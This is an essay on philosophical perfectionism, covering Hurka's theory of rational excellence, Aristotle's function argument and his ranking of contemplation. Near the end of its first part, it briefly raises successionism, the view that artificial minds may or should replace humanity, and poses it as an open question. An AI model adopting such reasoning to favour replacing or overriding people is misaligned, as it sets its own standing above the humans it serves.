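# Perfectionism and the Intrinsic Value of Intelligence

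## What perfectionism says is good

Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that excellence is good in itself. On this view, knowledge, difficult achievements and the development of one's capacities make a life or a world better, apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. In *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka (2021) counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche among its defenders. Hurka also defends it, and much recent writing on the subject starts from his theory of human nature and rational excellence.

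Many of the goods that perfectionists value depend on reasoning, so perfectionism bears on what intelligence is worth, though stating exactly how requires a few distinctions.

### Good in itself and good for someone

Money is the standard example of something good only for what it leads to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), money buys a house in a desirable school district, the house brings an adequate education, and the education may itself be good only for what comes of it. We can ask why each of these is good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that the questions must end at something whose goodness does not come from anything else. Philosophers call that kind of value intrinsic, and the value of the money and the house instrumental. A thing can have both. Mathematics is useful,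 for example, and perfectionists hold that understanding it would be good even if nothing came of it.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is intrinsically good by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He later held that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties. Perfectionists do better without that restriction, because their central goods depend partly on things outside the person. As Hurka points out in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (2020), knowledge requires that a belief match the world, and achievement requires that an effort change it. Without the restriction, "intrinsic" means only that the thing is good apart from its results.

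Something can also be good for someone without being good. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may well deny that it is a good thing. Nor does goodness always benefit the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but does not benefit the painting. A being's welfare, or well-being, is how well its life goes for it. Philosophers call what is good with no "for" attached "good simpliciter" or, more plainly, "simply good".

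"Good" has another use, in phrases like "a good knife" and "a good thief", where it only rates a thing against others of its kind. Becoming a more skilful thief does not make the world better, and may not make the thief's life better either. Excellence seems at first to be goodness of this kind, so a perfectionist has to say which excellences are good in themselves, and why skill at mathematics is one of them and skill at picking pockets is not.

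Hurka thinks ethics does not need both "good" and "good for". One hedonist might argue that we ought to promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Another might argue just that we ought to promote what is simply good and that only pleasure is simply good. Both promote pleasure on the same basis, so Hurka concludes that the step through "good for" adds nothing. Richard Kraut thinks instead that "simply good" is the unnecessary concept. Joseph Raz takes a position between them, holding that a novel is good for its reader because it is an excellent novel. Theunissen, in *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, replies to Raz that readers respond to particular qualities, such as a book's being tender or formally interesting, and that these can explain the benefit without a further property of simple goodness.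 Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, judges that the conceptual arguments have not yet been decisive either way.

The two phrases are still worth distinguishing, because perfectionists use them to make different claims. Some offer an account of welfare, on which excellence makes a life better for the person living it. Others say that excellence makes a life admirable or the world better, whether or not it benefits the person. A mathematician who ruins her health to finish a proof may have an excellent life but low welfare. *Well-being and excellence* distinguishes welfare, excellence and usefulness as types of goodness, and treats excellence as primary.

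### An idler and a mathematician

Consider an idler and a mathematician. The idler lives cheerfully for eighty years on a modest inheritance, sleeping late, sitting in the sun and wanting nothing he does not have. The mathematician works on hard problems in number theory, sleeps badly, abandons most of what she starts and always wants the next result. By the end of her life she has proved several deep theorems, but nobody ever finds a use for them, and the idler has had far more pleasure and far less frustration.

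Hedonism holds that a person's good is the balance of pleasure over pain, so it implies that the idler has had a much better life. A hedonist can praise the theorems for the pleasure they give other people, but that value is instrumental, and little of it remains in this example.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the simplest version, the idler again has the better life, because his few desires all came true while most of the mathematician's did not. More careful versions count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. On these versions, the mathematician's life might be better if the idler simply doesn't know what he is missing, but not if he would still prefer the sun after learning what number theory is like.

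Perfectionists say that the mathematician's life contains something of great value that the idler's lacks, and would contain it even if she had taken no pleasure in the work. They think she wanted to prove her theorems because she saw that they were worth proving, and that her wanting to prove them is not what made them worth proving. Aristotle made the general point when he wrote that desire follows opinion, rather than the reverse.

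The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) notes that perfectionists can still count some experiences as good, but they reject the claim that all intrinsic human goods are pleasant experiences. A perfectionist who counts pleasure as a good could prefer the idler's life overall if the mathematician were miserable enough. If the mathematician had been as happy and satisfied as the idler, all three theories could imply that her life was good, but for different reasons.

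Two thought experiments strengthen the case against hedonism. Moore compared a world containing only pleasure with a world that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to prefer the world of pure pleasure, which Moore found absurd. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give a person any experiences she liked without her knowing that they were false. A proof that someone really thinks through inside the machine is still a proof, so suppose that the machine gives a mathematician only the feeling of having proved a theorem. A hedonist will say that nothing is missing, a desire theorist that the mathematician wanted to prove a theorem and did not, and a perfectionist that there was no achievement.

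Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, which would explain why we recoil from the machine without making the recoil evidence about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsound to dismiss hedonism on a quick run through this one example. The comparison between the idler and the mathematician calls for similar caution. Mathematicians usually do benefit other people, so our admiration for her may be partly gratitude, even after we stipulate that her theorems are useless. Someone who has set all that aside and still thinks the idler lived better has not misunderstood anything, and has a reason to reject perfectionism.

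### What makes the theorems good

Perfectionists disagree about why the mathematician's work is valuable. On the traditional view, reason is essential to human beings, their good lies in developing what is essential to them, and hard mathematics develops reason to a high degree. This is human-nature perfectionism, which Hurka calls perfectionism in the narrow sense.

The other answer, called objective-goods perfectionism or perfectionism in the broad sense, is that knowledge and achievement are good, but not because of anything about human nature. Friendship and the appreciation of beauty may also be good in this way. John Rawls, an opponent of perfectionism, described it in this broad sense, as a concern with human excellence "in art, science and culture", and Derek Parfit wrote of "the best things in life".

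Human-nature perfectionism offers a single reason why knowledge belongs among the goods, but it needs an account of human nature that gives believable results and explains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that any account does both. Objective-goods perfectionism does not need such an account, but a bare list of goods does not explain why knowledge is on it and, say, a large collection of bottle tops is not. Neither version implies that there is one best way to live. One person may do best at music and another at athletics, and some goods may be equal in value or impossible to rank.

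The two versions also differ in how they treat non-human creatures. If a being's good is to develop its own nature, then each kind of being has its own standard. *Prudential Perfectionism* counts this in favour of such a theory, because it explains why a person's good should differ from a housecat's. Cats do well by exercising their own characteristic capacities, and they lose nothing by not learning algebra.

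Both versions described so far place excellence in somebody's life, but defenders of non-humanistic perfectionism hold that great works of art and science have a value beyond any effect on human lives. Some philosophers say something similar about parts of the natural world. Thomas Nagel, whom Theunissen quotes, defined perfectionist value as the intrinsic value of achievements or creations "apart from their value to individuals who value or use them". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Steven Wall classes non-humanistic versions under objective-goods perfectionism, since they too make no appeal to human nature. On the non-humanistic view, if the mathematician died on the day she finished her last proof and nobody ever read it, something valuable would still exist. And if the value lies in the proof, it is hard to see why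 it should matter who, or what, produced it.

### From value to action and politics

As Haji (2010) explains in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) begins with a theory of value, on which the development of human nature is intrinsically good. It then adds a principle of right action, which directs each of us to promote the greatest development of all human beings at all times. This principle is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone has the same goal and nobody may give extra weight to their own perfection.

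One can accept the theory of value without accepting that principle. Some perfectionists tell each person to pursue their own perfection, and account for duties to others by counting justice and benevolence among a person's excellences. Others treat the promotion of excellence as one moral principle among several. They have a strong reason to do so, because a purely maximising version could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with a great deal. A separate principle against harming people would block this.

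Perfectionist ethics also allows for duties to oneself. Kant disagreed with the maximisers on most points, but he held that a person has a duty to develop his talents and not to devote his life entirely to idleness and pleasure. If that is right, the idler has done something wrong, even though he has harmed nobody and has no wish to live differently.

In politics, perfectionism is the view that a state may promote good ways of living because they are good. Its opponents believe in state neutrality, the view that governments should not justify what they do by appeal to ideals that reasonable citizens dispute. A neutralist can support public money for an institute of number theory because the research may one day be useful. A political perfectionist can also support it because understanding numbers is good in itself. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, warns against confusing this doctrine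 with perfectionism about well-being. The two are distinct, since one may think the mathematician's life far better than the idler's and also think that the state should not say so. Perfectionist ethics creates some presumption in favour of perfectionist politics, but the presumption can fail, for instance if official efforts to promote excellence tend to stifle it.

### Minds greater than ours

Perfectionists have mostly written about human beings, but some of their reasons for valuing knowledge and achievement also apply to other minds. Suppose some minds understood far more than any person can. If the only good at issue is the development of human nature, their knowledge gives them none of it. But if knowledge is good in itself, whether or not the knower is human, such minds would seem to have more of the good than we do. If everyone should also promote as much excellence as possible,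 there appears to be a case for creating such minds, perhaps even to our detriment. Some people now argue for successionism, the view that artificial minds may or should take humanity's place, and perfectionism looks like a possible source of premises for it. If rational excellence is good in itself, is a world of greater minds better than ours?

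## Aristotle on human function and the life of the intellect

Philosophers who derive the human good from human nature are usually developing an argument of Aristotle's. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that people live well by using reason excellently. In the last book, he recommends a life of thought because it resembles the life of a god, whose mind he believed to be greater than ours.

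### The function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the highest good, which we want for its own sake and for whose sake we want everything else. He thinks everyone will agree to call it *eudaimonia*. Translators usually write "happiness", but he uses the word as a synonym for living well, not as the name of a feeling. People disagree about what living well is, and some identify it with pleasure, others with wealth or honour. To get further, Aristotle asks in Book I, chapter 7 what the *ergon* of a human being is, meaning its function or characteristic work.

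1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. This holds of flute-players and sculptors.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet.
3. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. We share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with horses, oxen and every other animal. What remains is the active life of the part of us that has reason.
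4. "Life" here means activity, not the mere possession of a capacity.
5. A lyre-player and a good lyre-player have the same function, but the good one performs it well, which means performing it with the excellence that belongs to it.
6. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with excellence. If there are several excellences, it is activity in accordance with the best and most complete of them, and it must fill a complete life.

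Aristotle uses "soul" to mean the capacities that make a body alive, so plants have souls too. His word for excellence, *aretē*, covers skill in reasoning as well as courage and justice, and translators often render it as "virtue".

The fourth step matters a lot for the value of intelligence. Aristotle says that someone could possess every excellence and sleep through life, and that Olympic crowns go to those who compete, not to the strongest people present. A being with an enormous intellect that it never used would have none of the good he describes.

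### Whether human beings have a function

Aristotle gives little support for the claim that human beings have a function. He mostly asks, rhetorically, whether carpenters could have one while man has none by nature. According to the reconstruction in Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021), he thinks it would be absurd for every craftsman and every organ to have a function but not human beings, since every craftsman is essentially a human being and the organs are parts of one.

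The idea that human beings have no function does not look absurd. A carpenter has a function because people want tables, and an eye has one because the animal needs to see. But nobody needs human beings in general for anything, unless some god made us for a purpose, and Aristotle does not appeal to a god here.

Aristotle's defenders reply that a function need not be a purpose. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, takes a thing's function to be how it does what it does, and holds that human beings do things by making rational choices. Scaltsas, in *Good, Reason and Objectivity in Aristotle*, reaches a similar result from Aristotle's metaphysics. What an organ is depends on the organism it serves, which is why Aristotle says that a severed finger is a finger only in name. Whole organisms do not belong to a larger organism in this way, and in the *Metaphysics* Aristotle suggests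 that the end of a human being may simply be the same as its essence. If so, we have to look for the human function in people's own capacities, not in their usefulness to something else.

On these readings the claim is easy to accept, since human beings plainly live in a characteristic way. But the argument's first step becomes harder to accept. A carpenter who works badly fails at what carpenters are for. If human beings are not for anything, we need some other reason to think that doing the characteristically human thing well is good.

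### Whether what is distinctive is good

In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams attacked the idea that our good lies in whatever sets us apart from other animals. He pointed out that we differ from them in many ways, and that someone who looked for the differences without preconceptions might end up urging people to spend their time making fire, having sex without regard to season, despoiling the environment or killing things for fun.

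Aristotle can partly answer the objection that making fire and killing for fun are also unique to humans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains, he draws on a biological theory in which the soul is a connected series of capacities, and he asks which level of the series is unique to humans, not which individual activities are. People make fire and kill for fun by reasoning, so these activities come under the same heading as justice and mathematics.

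The difficulty then returns in another form, because cruel people can reason very well. Aristotle recognizes this in Book VI, where he calls the bare ability to find the means to any goal "cleverness" and counts it as praiseworthy only when the goal is noble. So he doesn't value every kind of intelligence, and he has to say which uses of reason are excellent, which the function argument cannot settle. Critics have long complained that the argument is too general to show that justice or courage is an excellence. The fairest reply is that Aristotle calls his conclusion an outline and spends most of the remaining books filling it in, for readers who already have decent habits.

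The word "peculiar" also raises a problem because of Aristotle's theology. He thinks that the god also reasons, or at least contemplates. If our good has to be something that no other being does, contemplation cannot be our good, although Aristotle later says that it is the best part of our good. Scaltsas reviews several attempts to deal with this. Richard Kraut takes Aristotle to mean only that reason is peculiar to us among animals. Jennifer Whiting thinks that "peculiar" refers to our essence, but Scaltsas objects that the human essence also includes growth and perception, which Aristotle has just excluded. Sarah Broadie suggests that rational activity is what we most truly are, whether or not others share it, and that we might even belong to the same species as the god in ethics, though not in biology. Scaltsas himself thinks that Aristotle means every activity in which reason plays a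 part, including practical activity, and not contemplation in particular.

If Broadie is right, Aristotle's account of the good would extend to any being whose life most truly consists in reasoning, whatever its species or body. Kraut's reading ties the argument more closely to human beings, but it also means that Aristotle uses distinctiveness only to separate us from the animals below us and has not yet said how we compare with any beings above us.

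### A good human being and what is good for one

In 1957 Peter Glassen accused Aristotle of a fallacy. Aristotle set out to discover what is good for a human being, but his argument seems to show what a good human being is. Dissoi Blogoi's *aristotle and immoralism* (2005) describes it as puzzling that scholars differ so much over this problem. David Bostock seems to treat it as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while others are not bothered by it.

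A skilful thief may live badly, and a good lyre-player may ruin her hands by playing. In *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, Lee gives the example of a male spider whose mate eats him after he has fertilised her. He may be an excellent specimen of his kind, but it would have been better for him not to be eaten.

Whiting's defence is the best known. According to a 2025 review of *Living together* (2023), a collection of her essays, she argues that Aristotle's account is normative "all the way down" and doesn't derive value from neutral facts about our species. One can't say what the function of a living kind is without already having some idea of what benefits its members. On this view, knowing what an oak is partly means knowing that drought is bad for it. Being a lyre-player or a thief is different, because a person can stop being either and may be better off for it. Nobody can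 benefit from ceasing to be human, because no human being would be left to benefit.

The defence gives Aristotle a reason to connect the two questions, so he is not making a simple mistake. But it does not settle whether reasoning well is what benefits us. A critic can accept that any idea of a living kind involves some idea of benefit, and still think that people benefit mostly from health, company and enough to eat.

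Aristotle reaches his conclusion by another route in the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main treatise on the subject. He repeatedly divides the goods that people can achieve and keeps the better class each time. On Lee's reconstruction, he prefers goods of the soul to external goods, activities to states, and complete excellence to incomplete. He arrives at the activity of complete excellence over a complete life without first saying what the human function is, so he never has to argue from what makes a human being good to what is good for a human being. However, the argument works only if readers accept his ranking at every division.

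### Contemplation and the god

In Book X, chapters 7 and 8, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks a life of *theōria*, or contemplation, as the best life and a life of public service as second best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that by *theōria* he means the activity of someone who already understands the basic causes of the universe, not the process of finding things out. On this view, a mathematician would be doing something better when she goes back over a proof she understands than when she was struggling to find it.

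Aristotle gives several reasons for ranking contemplation above other activities. Intellect is the best thing in us, and its objects are the best things that anyone can know. We can contemplate more continuously than we can do anything else. A wise person can contemplate alone, whereas a just person needs other people to treat justly. We value contemplation only for its own sake, but we fight wars for the sake of peace. Continuity and independence are odd tests of value unless one already assumes that the ideal is a being that never tires and needs nobody.

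Aristotle admits that a life of pure contemplation would be too high for a human being, and that anyone who lives it does so because something divine is present in him. He still tells us to live, as far as we can, by the highest thing in us, and rejects the view that mortals should keep to mortal thoughts.

In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, Aristotle argues that the gods' activity must be contemplation. He thinks it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, so they do not act justly in our sense. They also have no dangers to face bravely and no money to give away. Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and active, and if they neither act in these ways nor produce things, only contemplation is left. He concludes that the human activity most like theirs is the happiest, and that happiness extends just as far as contemplation does. Other animals have no share in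 happiness because they cannot contemplate.

Book XII of his *Metaphysics* describes the god more fully, as an eternal, unchanging intellect that moves the heavens the way an object of love moves a lover. Its whole being is activity, because if it merely had the capacity to think, it might tire, and it would be no more admirable than a sleeper. It must also think about the best thing there is, since thinking about anything less would make it worse. The god is itself the best thing, so Aristotle concludes that its thinking is a thinking about thinking. The god always enjoys the state that we reach now and then.

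In Book VI, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that political wisdom cannot be the highest knowledge, because it deals with human affairs and man is not the best thing in the universe. He adds that even if man is the best of the animals, this makes no difference, since other things are far more divine, most plainly the heavenly bodies.

So Aristotle's view already places a non-human intellect, the god's, above every human one, by a standard that applies to both. That standard is not general cleverness, because the god solves no problems and makes no plans. A being that surpassed us only at those things would be no closer to the god than we are.

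Scholars disagree about how far this ranking governs human life. On a strict intellectualist reading, contemplation is the single best good, and some have taken Aristotle to mean that we should act unethically if that would leave more time for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that conclusion because a philosopher still needs justice and temperance to live a life of thought. Whiting holds that the highest human good is a mixed life of contemplation and political activity. Her reading fits Aristotle's remark that the contemplative person, being human and living among others, chooses to act virtuously.

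### Whether to wish for a god's life

In Book VIII, chapter 7, Aristotle considers whether we should wish a god's life for the people we love, if it is better than ours. Friendship cannot survive too great a distance between the friends, and a god is too far from us to be a friend. People therefore wondered whether friends really wish each other the greatest goods, such as being gods. Aristotle answers that if we wish a friend well for his own sake, he has to remain the sort of being he is, so we wish him the greatest goods as a human being. He adds that perhaps we do not wish him even all of those, because each of us wishes good things most of all for himself.

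Aristotle applies the same thought to what we wish for ourselves in Book IX, chapter 4. No one would choose to have every good on condition of first becoming someone else. He notes in support that the god possesses the good even now. If we wanted only that the highest good exist somewhere, we would already have what we want. But the god's happiness does not satisfy anyone's wish to live well, because each of us wants a good life for the person he is.

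The two passages count against wanting a greater mind to take our place, at least for our own sake or for our friends'. Replacing a friend with a wiser being does not benefit the friend, even if the wiser being's life is better by the standard of Book X. Aristotle can therefore rank the god above us without wishing that we were gods.

Aristotle's remarks are about what people wish for themselves and their friends, so they do not show that a world containing the greater mind would be no better. He never tells anyone to produce as much contemplation as possible, wherever it may occur, and someone who accepts that principle will think he has left out the question that matters.

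Aristotle's account of what a person is also weakens his condition that a friend must stay the sort of being he is. In the same chapter of Book IX he says that the thinking part of a man seems to be the man himself, or more so than any other part. He repeats the idea in Book X, adding that it would be strange to choose the life of something else over one's own. If each of us is mainly an intellect, then someone whose intellect grew far beyond the human range might remain the same person, and would gain more of his own good. The condition would then rule out much less than it first appears to. If we are instead animals who reason, with bodies, families and cities, the same change could amount to becoming someone else.

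## Hurka's theory of human nature and rational excellence

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka keeps Aristotle's claim that our good lies in developing our nature, but changes the account of what our nature is. Aristotle started from what is peculiar to human beings, and gave little reason to think that doing what only humans do is good. In *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka (2014) describes his approach as putting "old perfectionist wine in new bottles", where the new bottles are ideas like Saul Kripke's account of essential properties. Hurka defends a theory of human nature in three chapters of *Perfectionism*. In the next eight, he works out what excellence consists in and how much of it a particular belief or action has. He thinks a reader could accept these eight chapters without accepting the first three.

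### What is essential to us

Bernard Williams pointed out that if human nature were whatever sets us apart from other species, it would include making fire and killing for fun. Fletcher observes that on this criterion there is no human nature if no capacity is unique to human beings. The criterion also makes our good depend, oddly, on other creatures. If astronomers discovered a planet whose inhabitants reason as well as we do, reasoning would no longer be unique to us, so it would stop being part of our good, although nothing about us had changed.

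Hurka instead looks for the properties essential to human beings, meaning those that nothing could lack and still be human. People who never made fire or killed for fun would still be human, so neither activity belongs to our nature. This test excludes many trivial and repellent traits without requiring anyone to judge beforehand that they are trivial or repellent.

However, this test is too broad. Every human being is necessarily identical with itself and necessarily takes up space, and it is hard to say what developing these properties would mean. Hurka's final definition therefore limits human nature to the properties that are essential to human beings and conditioned on their being living things. This excludes taking up space, which stones also do, but not digesting food or making plans, which require being alive.

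This definition does not require a property to be unique to humans. If the inhabitants of the other planet reason, then reasoning may be essential to them too, and it is just as much a part of our good. When Hurka discusses an excellence, he often notes that other animals lack it. In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) explained that he does not think being distinctive matters in itself. But if human lives can have value that animal lives do not, the difference must come from properties that we have and they lack.

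### From explanation to three kinds of excellence

Hurka identifies the human essence by looking for the properties that explain the others. Surveying people would not be enough, because a property that everyone happens to have may still be accidental. Gold, one of Kripke's examples, is yellow, heavy and easy to shape. Scientists explain these features by the structure of its atoms, each of which has 79 protons, so having 79 protons is essential to gold. Gold that had somehow lost its colour would still be gold, but a yellow metal whose atoms had a different number of protons would not be.

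To apply the method to ourselves, we ask what best explains how human beings live and act. Part of the explanation is bodily. We move, breathe and grow as we do because of how our muscles, lungs and nerves work. The rest is psychological. A woman runs down the street because she wants to catch a bus and thinks it is about to leave. A dog chasing a ball also has wants and beliefs of some kind, but much of what people do makes sense only if theirs are more sophisticated. Someone who pays into a pension at thirty is thinking about a time decades away, and each monthly payment is one step in a larger plan.

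Hurka concludes that we are essentially living bodies of a certain kind, with theoretical and practical rationality, and that each part of this nature has its own form of excellence. Physical excellence is the body functioning to a high degree, as in good health and especially in athletics. Theoretical excellence is the highly developed use of reason in forming beliefs, and practical excellence is its highly developed use in forming aims and carrying them out. Hurka calls the theory Aristotelian, but he departs from most of the tradition by denying that a person's perfection has to include treating other people well, so on his view an unscrupulous general can have a great deal of practical excellence.

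Moving from reason to particular goods takes some judgement. Von Kriegstein explains in *Perfection and Success* that Hurka recognises several plausible views of what it means to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree, and chooses knowledge as the most valuable of them.

### Extent

When Hurka interviewed for a job at Harvard, he was asked whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island, and he admits that he could have answered better. His considered answer is that such knowledge has a very small value, so acquiring it would almost always keep us from something better. He prefers this to saying that trivial knowledge has no value, because any cut-off would have the strange result that a large number of truths just below it would together be worth less than a single truth just above it.

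Hurka measures the quality of a belief or goal by its form, not its subject matter. If reasoning is good because it belongs to our nature, a belief should be better when holding it takes more highly developed reason, whether the belief is about the stars or the popular music of the 1960s. He disagrees with Aristotle, who thought the best knowledge was of the best things. Hurka thinks that understanding the causes of pleasure is not intrinsically better than understanding the causes of pain.

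One of Hurka's two measures is extent. A truth has more extent when it concerns more objects at more times and places. The laws of motion have more extent than a law about bodies falling on Earth, which has far more than a truth about one lawn. Hurka argues that extent should matter because grasping extensive truths takes rational powers that reach beyond our immediate surroundings. He also argues that if knowledge is a match between the mind and the world, someone who knows a more extensive truth has matched more of the world.

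Hurka holds that each increase in a truth's extent, or how much it covers, adds less value than the one before, and that the total value has an upper bound. His reason is that if value rose in proportion to extent, a single law about all matter would be worth vastly more than any particular fact.

Goals have extent as well, in the times, places and especially the people they include. A plan for one's whole life has more extent than a plan for the weekend, and so does the aim of keeping up a tradition that others began and later generations will continue. Hurka suggests that Aristotle and other classical philosophers may have taken political life as the model of an active life because a political leader's goals include a great many people. Our goals cannot reach as far as our knowledge, because we know about distant stars that we cannot affect.

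### Dominance

Hurka is less sure how much weight extent deserves, and thinks that his other measure, dominance, may be more important. A truth has more dominance in someone's mind the more other truths that person uses it to explain. Only explanations the person has actually made count, so a law that could explain a thousand facts has no dominance in the mind of a student who has merely memorised it.

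A simple way to score dominance is to give each truth one point for being known and one more for every truth it helps to explain. Hurka uses this scheme for seven truths, calls it the most simple-minded way of assigning numbers, and attaches no significance to the numbers. Suppose four people each know 21 truths.

| How the 21 truths are connected | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | 21 × 1 | 21 |
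| One law explains the other 20 | 21 + (20 × 1) | 41 |
| One law explains four principles, each of which explains four facts | 21 + (4 × 5) + (16 × 1) | 57 |
| A single chain, in which each truth explains the next | 21 + 20 + 19 + … + 1 | 231 |

The person with one law and 20 consequences has almost twice the score of the person with 21 scattered facts, although both know 21 truths. The person with intermediate principles does better still, because each fact has two explanations above it. Hurka thinks an explanatory system is what G. E. Moore called an "organic unity", a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own.

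The last row is a reason to distrust the simple scoring, because good theories explain a lot from a little and a long chain of single explanations does not. Hurka's proposal to give more credit for explaining truths of different kinds partly fixes this. Newton's theory was a great advance because it explained both the fall of bodies on Earth and the movements of the planets, which people had thought were separate subjects. Hurka also gives more credit for precision, so knowing that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared is better than knowing that the figure is between eight and twelve.

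A system of beliefs can keep much of its value even when part of it is mistaken, as when a physicist holds a well-supported theory that later turns out to be wrong. If the law at the top is false but the person had good evidence for it, Hurka suggests that it might get half the points it would otherwise have. The total of 41 in the table would then fall to 30.5, because the 20 facts keep their own points.

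Extent and dominance often go together, but not always. Hurka once walked past a pond north of Toronto that university biologists were studying. He thought that their subject was very narrow, but that they must have understood in detail how the temperature of the water affected each species, so their knowledge had little extent but a lot of dominance.

Beliefs are connected by explanation, and goals by means and ends. A goal has more dominance when a person achieves more goals as means to it. Climbing a mountain on a particular day has little extent, but the climber must first train, raise money, choose a route and do dozens of other things. With 20 steps and one summit, the illustrative score is again 41. Complex projects like this are difficult because they have more points where something crucial can go wrong and more to keep in order. Variety also matters, so an assembly-line worker who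 makes the same movement a thousand times gets little credit for the repetitions.

Because the measures are formal, achieving a trivial goal can be as good as achieving an important one, which is why Hurka thinks highly of golf and chess. An elaborate plan to torture people would also score well. Hurka's first reply is that the torturer's success has some value as an achievement, but the viciousness of pursuing such a goal outweighs it. His second is that an evil goal cancels the value altogether. He concedes that the outweighing may be hard to guarantee for achievements, and it would be harder for more complex plans. The second reply is safer, but it gives up part of the claim that only form matters.

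### Whether human nature explains anything

Philip Kitcher's *Essence and perfection* (1999) uses Hurka's book as the test case for a wider attack on objective theories of the good. Kitcher thinks that such theories have to explain why certain things are good, and that human nature cannot explain this. One of his objections is that Hurka's theory picks out the wrong properties. Sweating is as much a part of human physiology as breathing, but nobody thinks that learning to produce elaborate sweat-stains makes a person's life better.

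A defender can probably deal with sweat-stains by saying that physical excellence belongs to the body as a whole, and that making patterns on a shirt does not make the body work any better. But other examples may be harder to answer. Von Kriegstein asks us to imagine discovering that discriminating against people we see as outsiders is a central human capacity. Most of us would doubt the principle that developing human nature is always good rather than conclude that discrimination is good, because we are surer that discrimination is not valuable in itself than we are of any such principle.

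Also, some human beings do not reason. A baby who dies in its first week never forms a plan but is certainly human. Replying that the baby belonged to a kind whose members normally come to reason weakens the claim that nothing could lack reason and still be human.

Dale Dorsey objects in *Three arguments for perfectionism* (2010) that even a theory with the right list would explain very little. If philosophers proved that rationality is not essential to human beings, then on Hurka's original theory we should stop thinking that knowledge is good on this ground. Dorsey thinks that no discovery about our essence, however convincing, would lead us to revise our judgements about what makes a life go well. We would instead change our account of human nature until it gave the answers we wanted. If so, the account of human nature depends on our judgements about value and cannot support them.

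Together the two objections pose a dilemma for Hurka. If he identifies our essence without relying on value judgements, the result may include things that are not good. If he lets those judgements guide him, the result will be plausible, but only because he made it so. For example, his requirement that a property be conditioned on our being alive excludes self-identity and taking up space from human nature, but one may suspect that he adopted it for that reason.

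Hurka's theory includes a moral principle, that developing human nature is good, so he does not claim to derive the good from neutral facts alone. He defends the principle directly in the first part of his book. Someone who finds it compelling in its own right can reasonably adjust the details until the theory fits their other convictions, as people do with most moral principles. Von Kriegstein accepts this defence, but he objects to philosophers who tell us to believe the principle because it yields an attractive list of goods, when they relied on that list at every stage of developing the theory. The fit between the theory and the list is then not independent evidence for the theory.

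Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all identify properties that make things good for a person. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing takes perfectionism to explain why those properties do so. This removes some of the competition between the theories, but it does not answer Dorsey, who doubts that facts about human nature explain this at all.

Von Kriegstein adds an objection that applies to Hurka's central examples. Two women might submit equally strong applications to the same university in successive years. The first is admitted, and the second is rejected only because the university gave an unusual number of places to rowers that year. One has achieved something and the other has failed, but they have developed their capacities equally well. The same is true of two careful scientists when only one has misleading evidence. If excellence is simply the development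 and exercise of human capacities, careful reasoning seems to have the same value whether or not it leads the scientist to the truth.

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka answered a similar worry by suggesting that human beings are essentially situated in the world, so their good can include successful relations with it. Von Kriegstein replies that being situated in the world is not a capacity anyone can exercise, and that people who fail are just as situated in the world as those who succeed. This seems right to me.

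and it leaves the original theory without a good account of why success matters.

### What Hurka kept

Hurka has since given up much of the narrow theory. In *On Normative Ethics* he says he still finds it intuitively appealing to ground the good in human nature but has become more sceptical about it. He is less confident that our best explanations of human behaviour pick out all and only the properties worth developing. Kitcher and Dorsey had made similar objections. He also came to regard moral virtue as a good, which the narrow theory has no room for. He now thinks knowledge and achievement are best valued on their own, and he stands by the account of them in *Perfectionism*.

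By 2001, according to von Kriegstein, Hurka had added pleasure as a good that does not depend on perfection. His 2011 book for general readers, *The Best Things in Life*, lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship as goods, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He had moved from perfectionism based on human nature to an objective-goods view that includes several kinds of good.

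Hurka therefore needs another explanation of why knowledge is on the list. He thinks the search for a deep foundation rarely succeeds, and that we do better to find general principles close to our ordinary judgements. Extent and dominance are two such principles. They explain why a law of physics is better to know than a count of grains of sand, and they show that knowledge and achievement have a similar structure. They will not persuade someone who sees no value in knowledge or achievement.

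Hurka's later view also makes success easier to account for. Hurka (2024) holds that justified belief and true belief each have some value, and that there is more value when the two are connected in the right way. He no longer has to show that the lucky scientist has developed her nature further than the unlucky one.

### A mind with more beliefs, better connected

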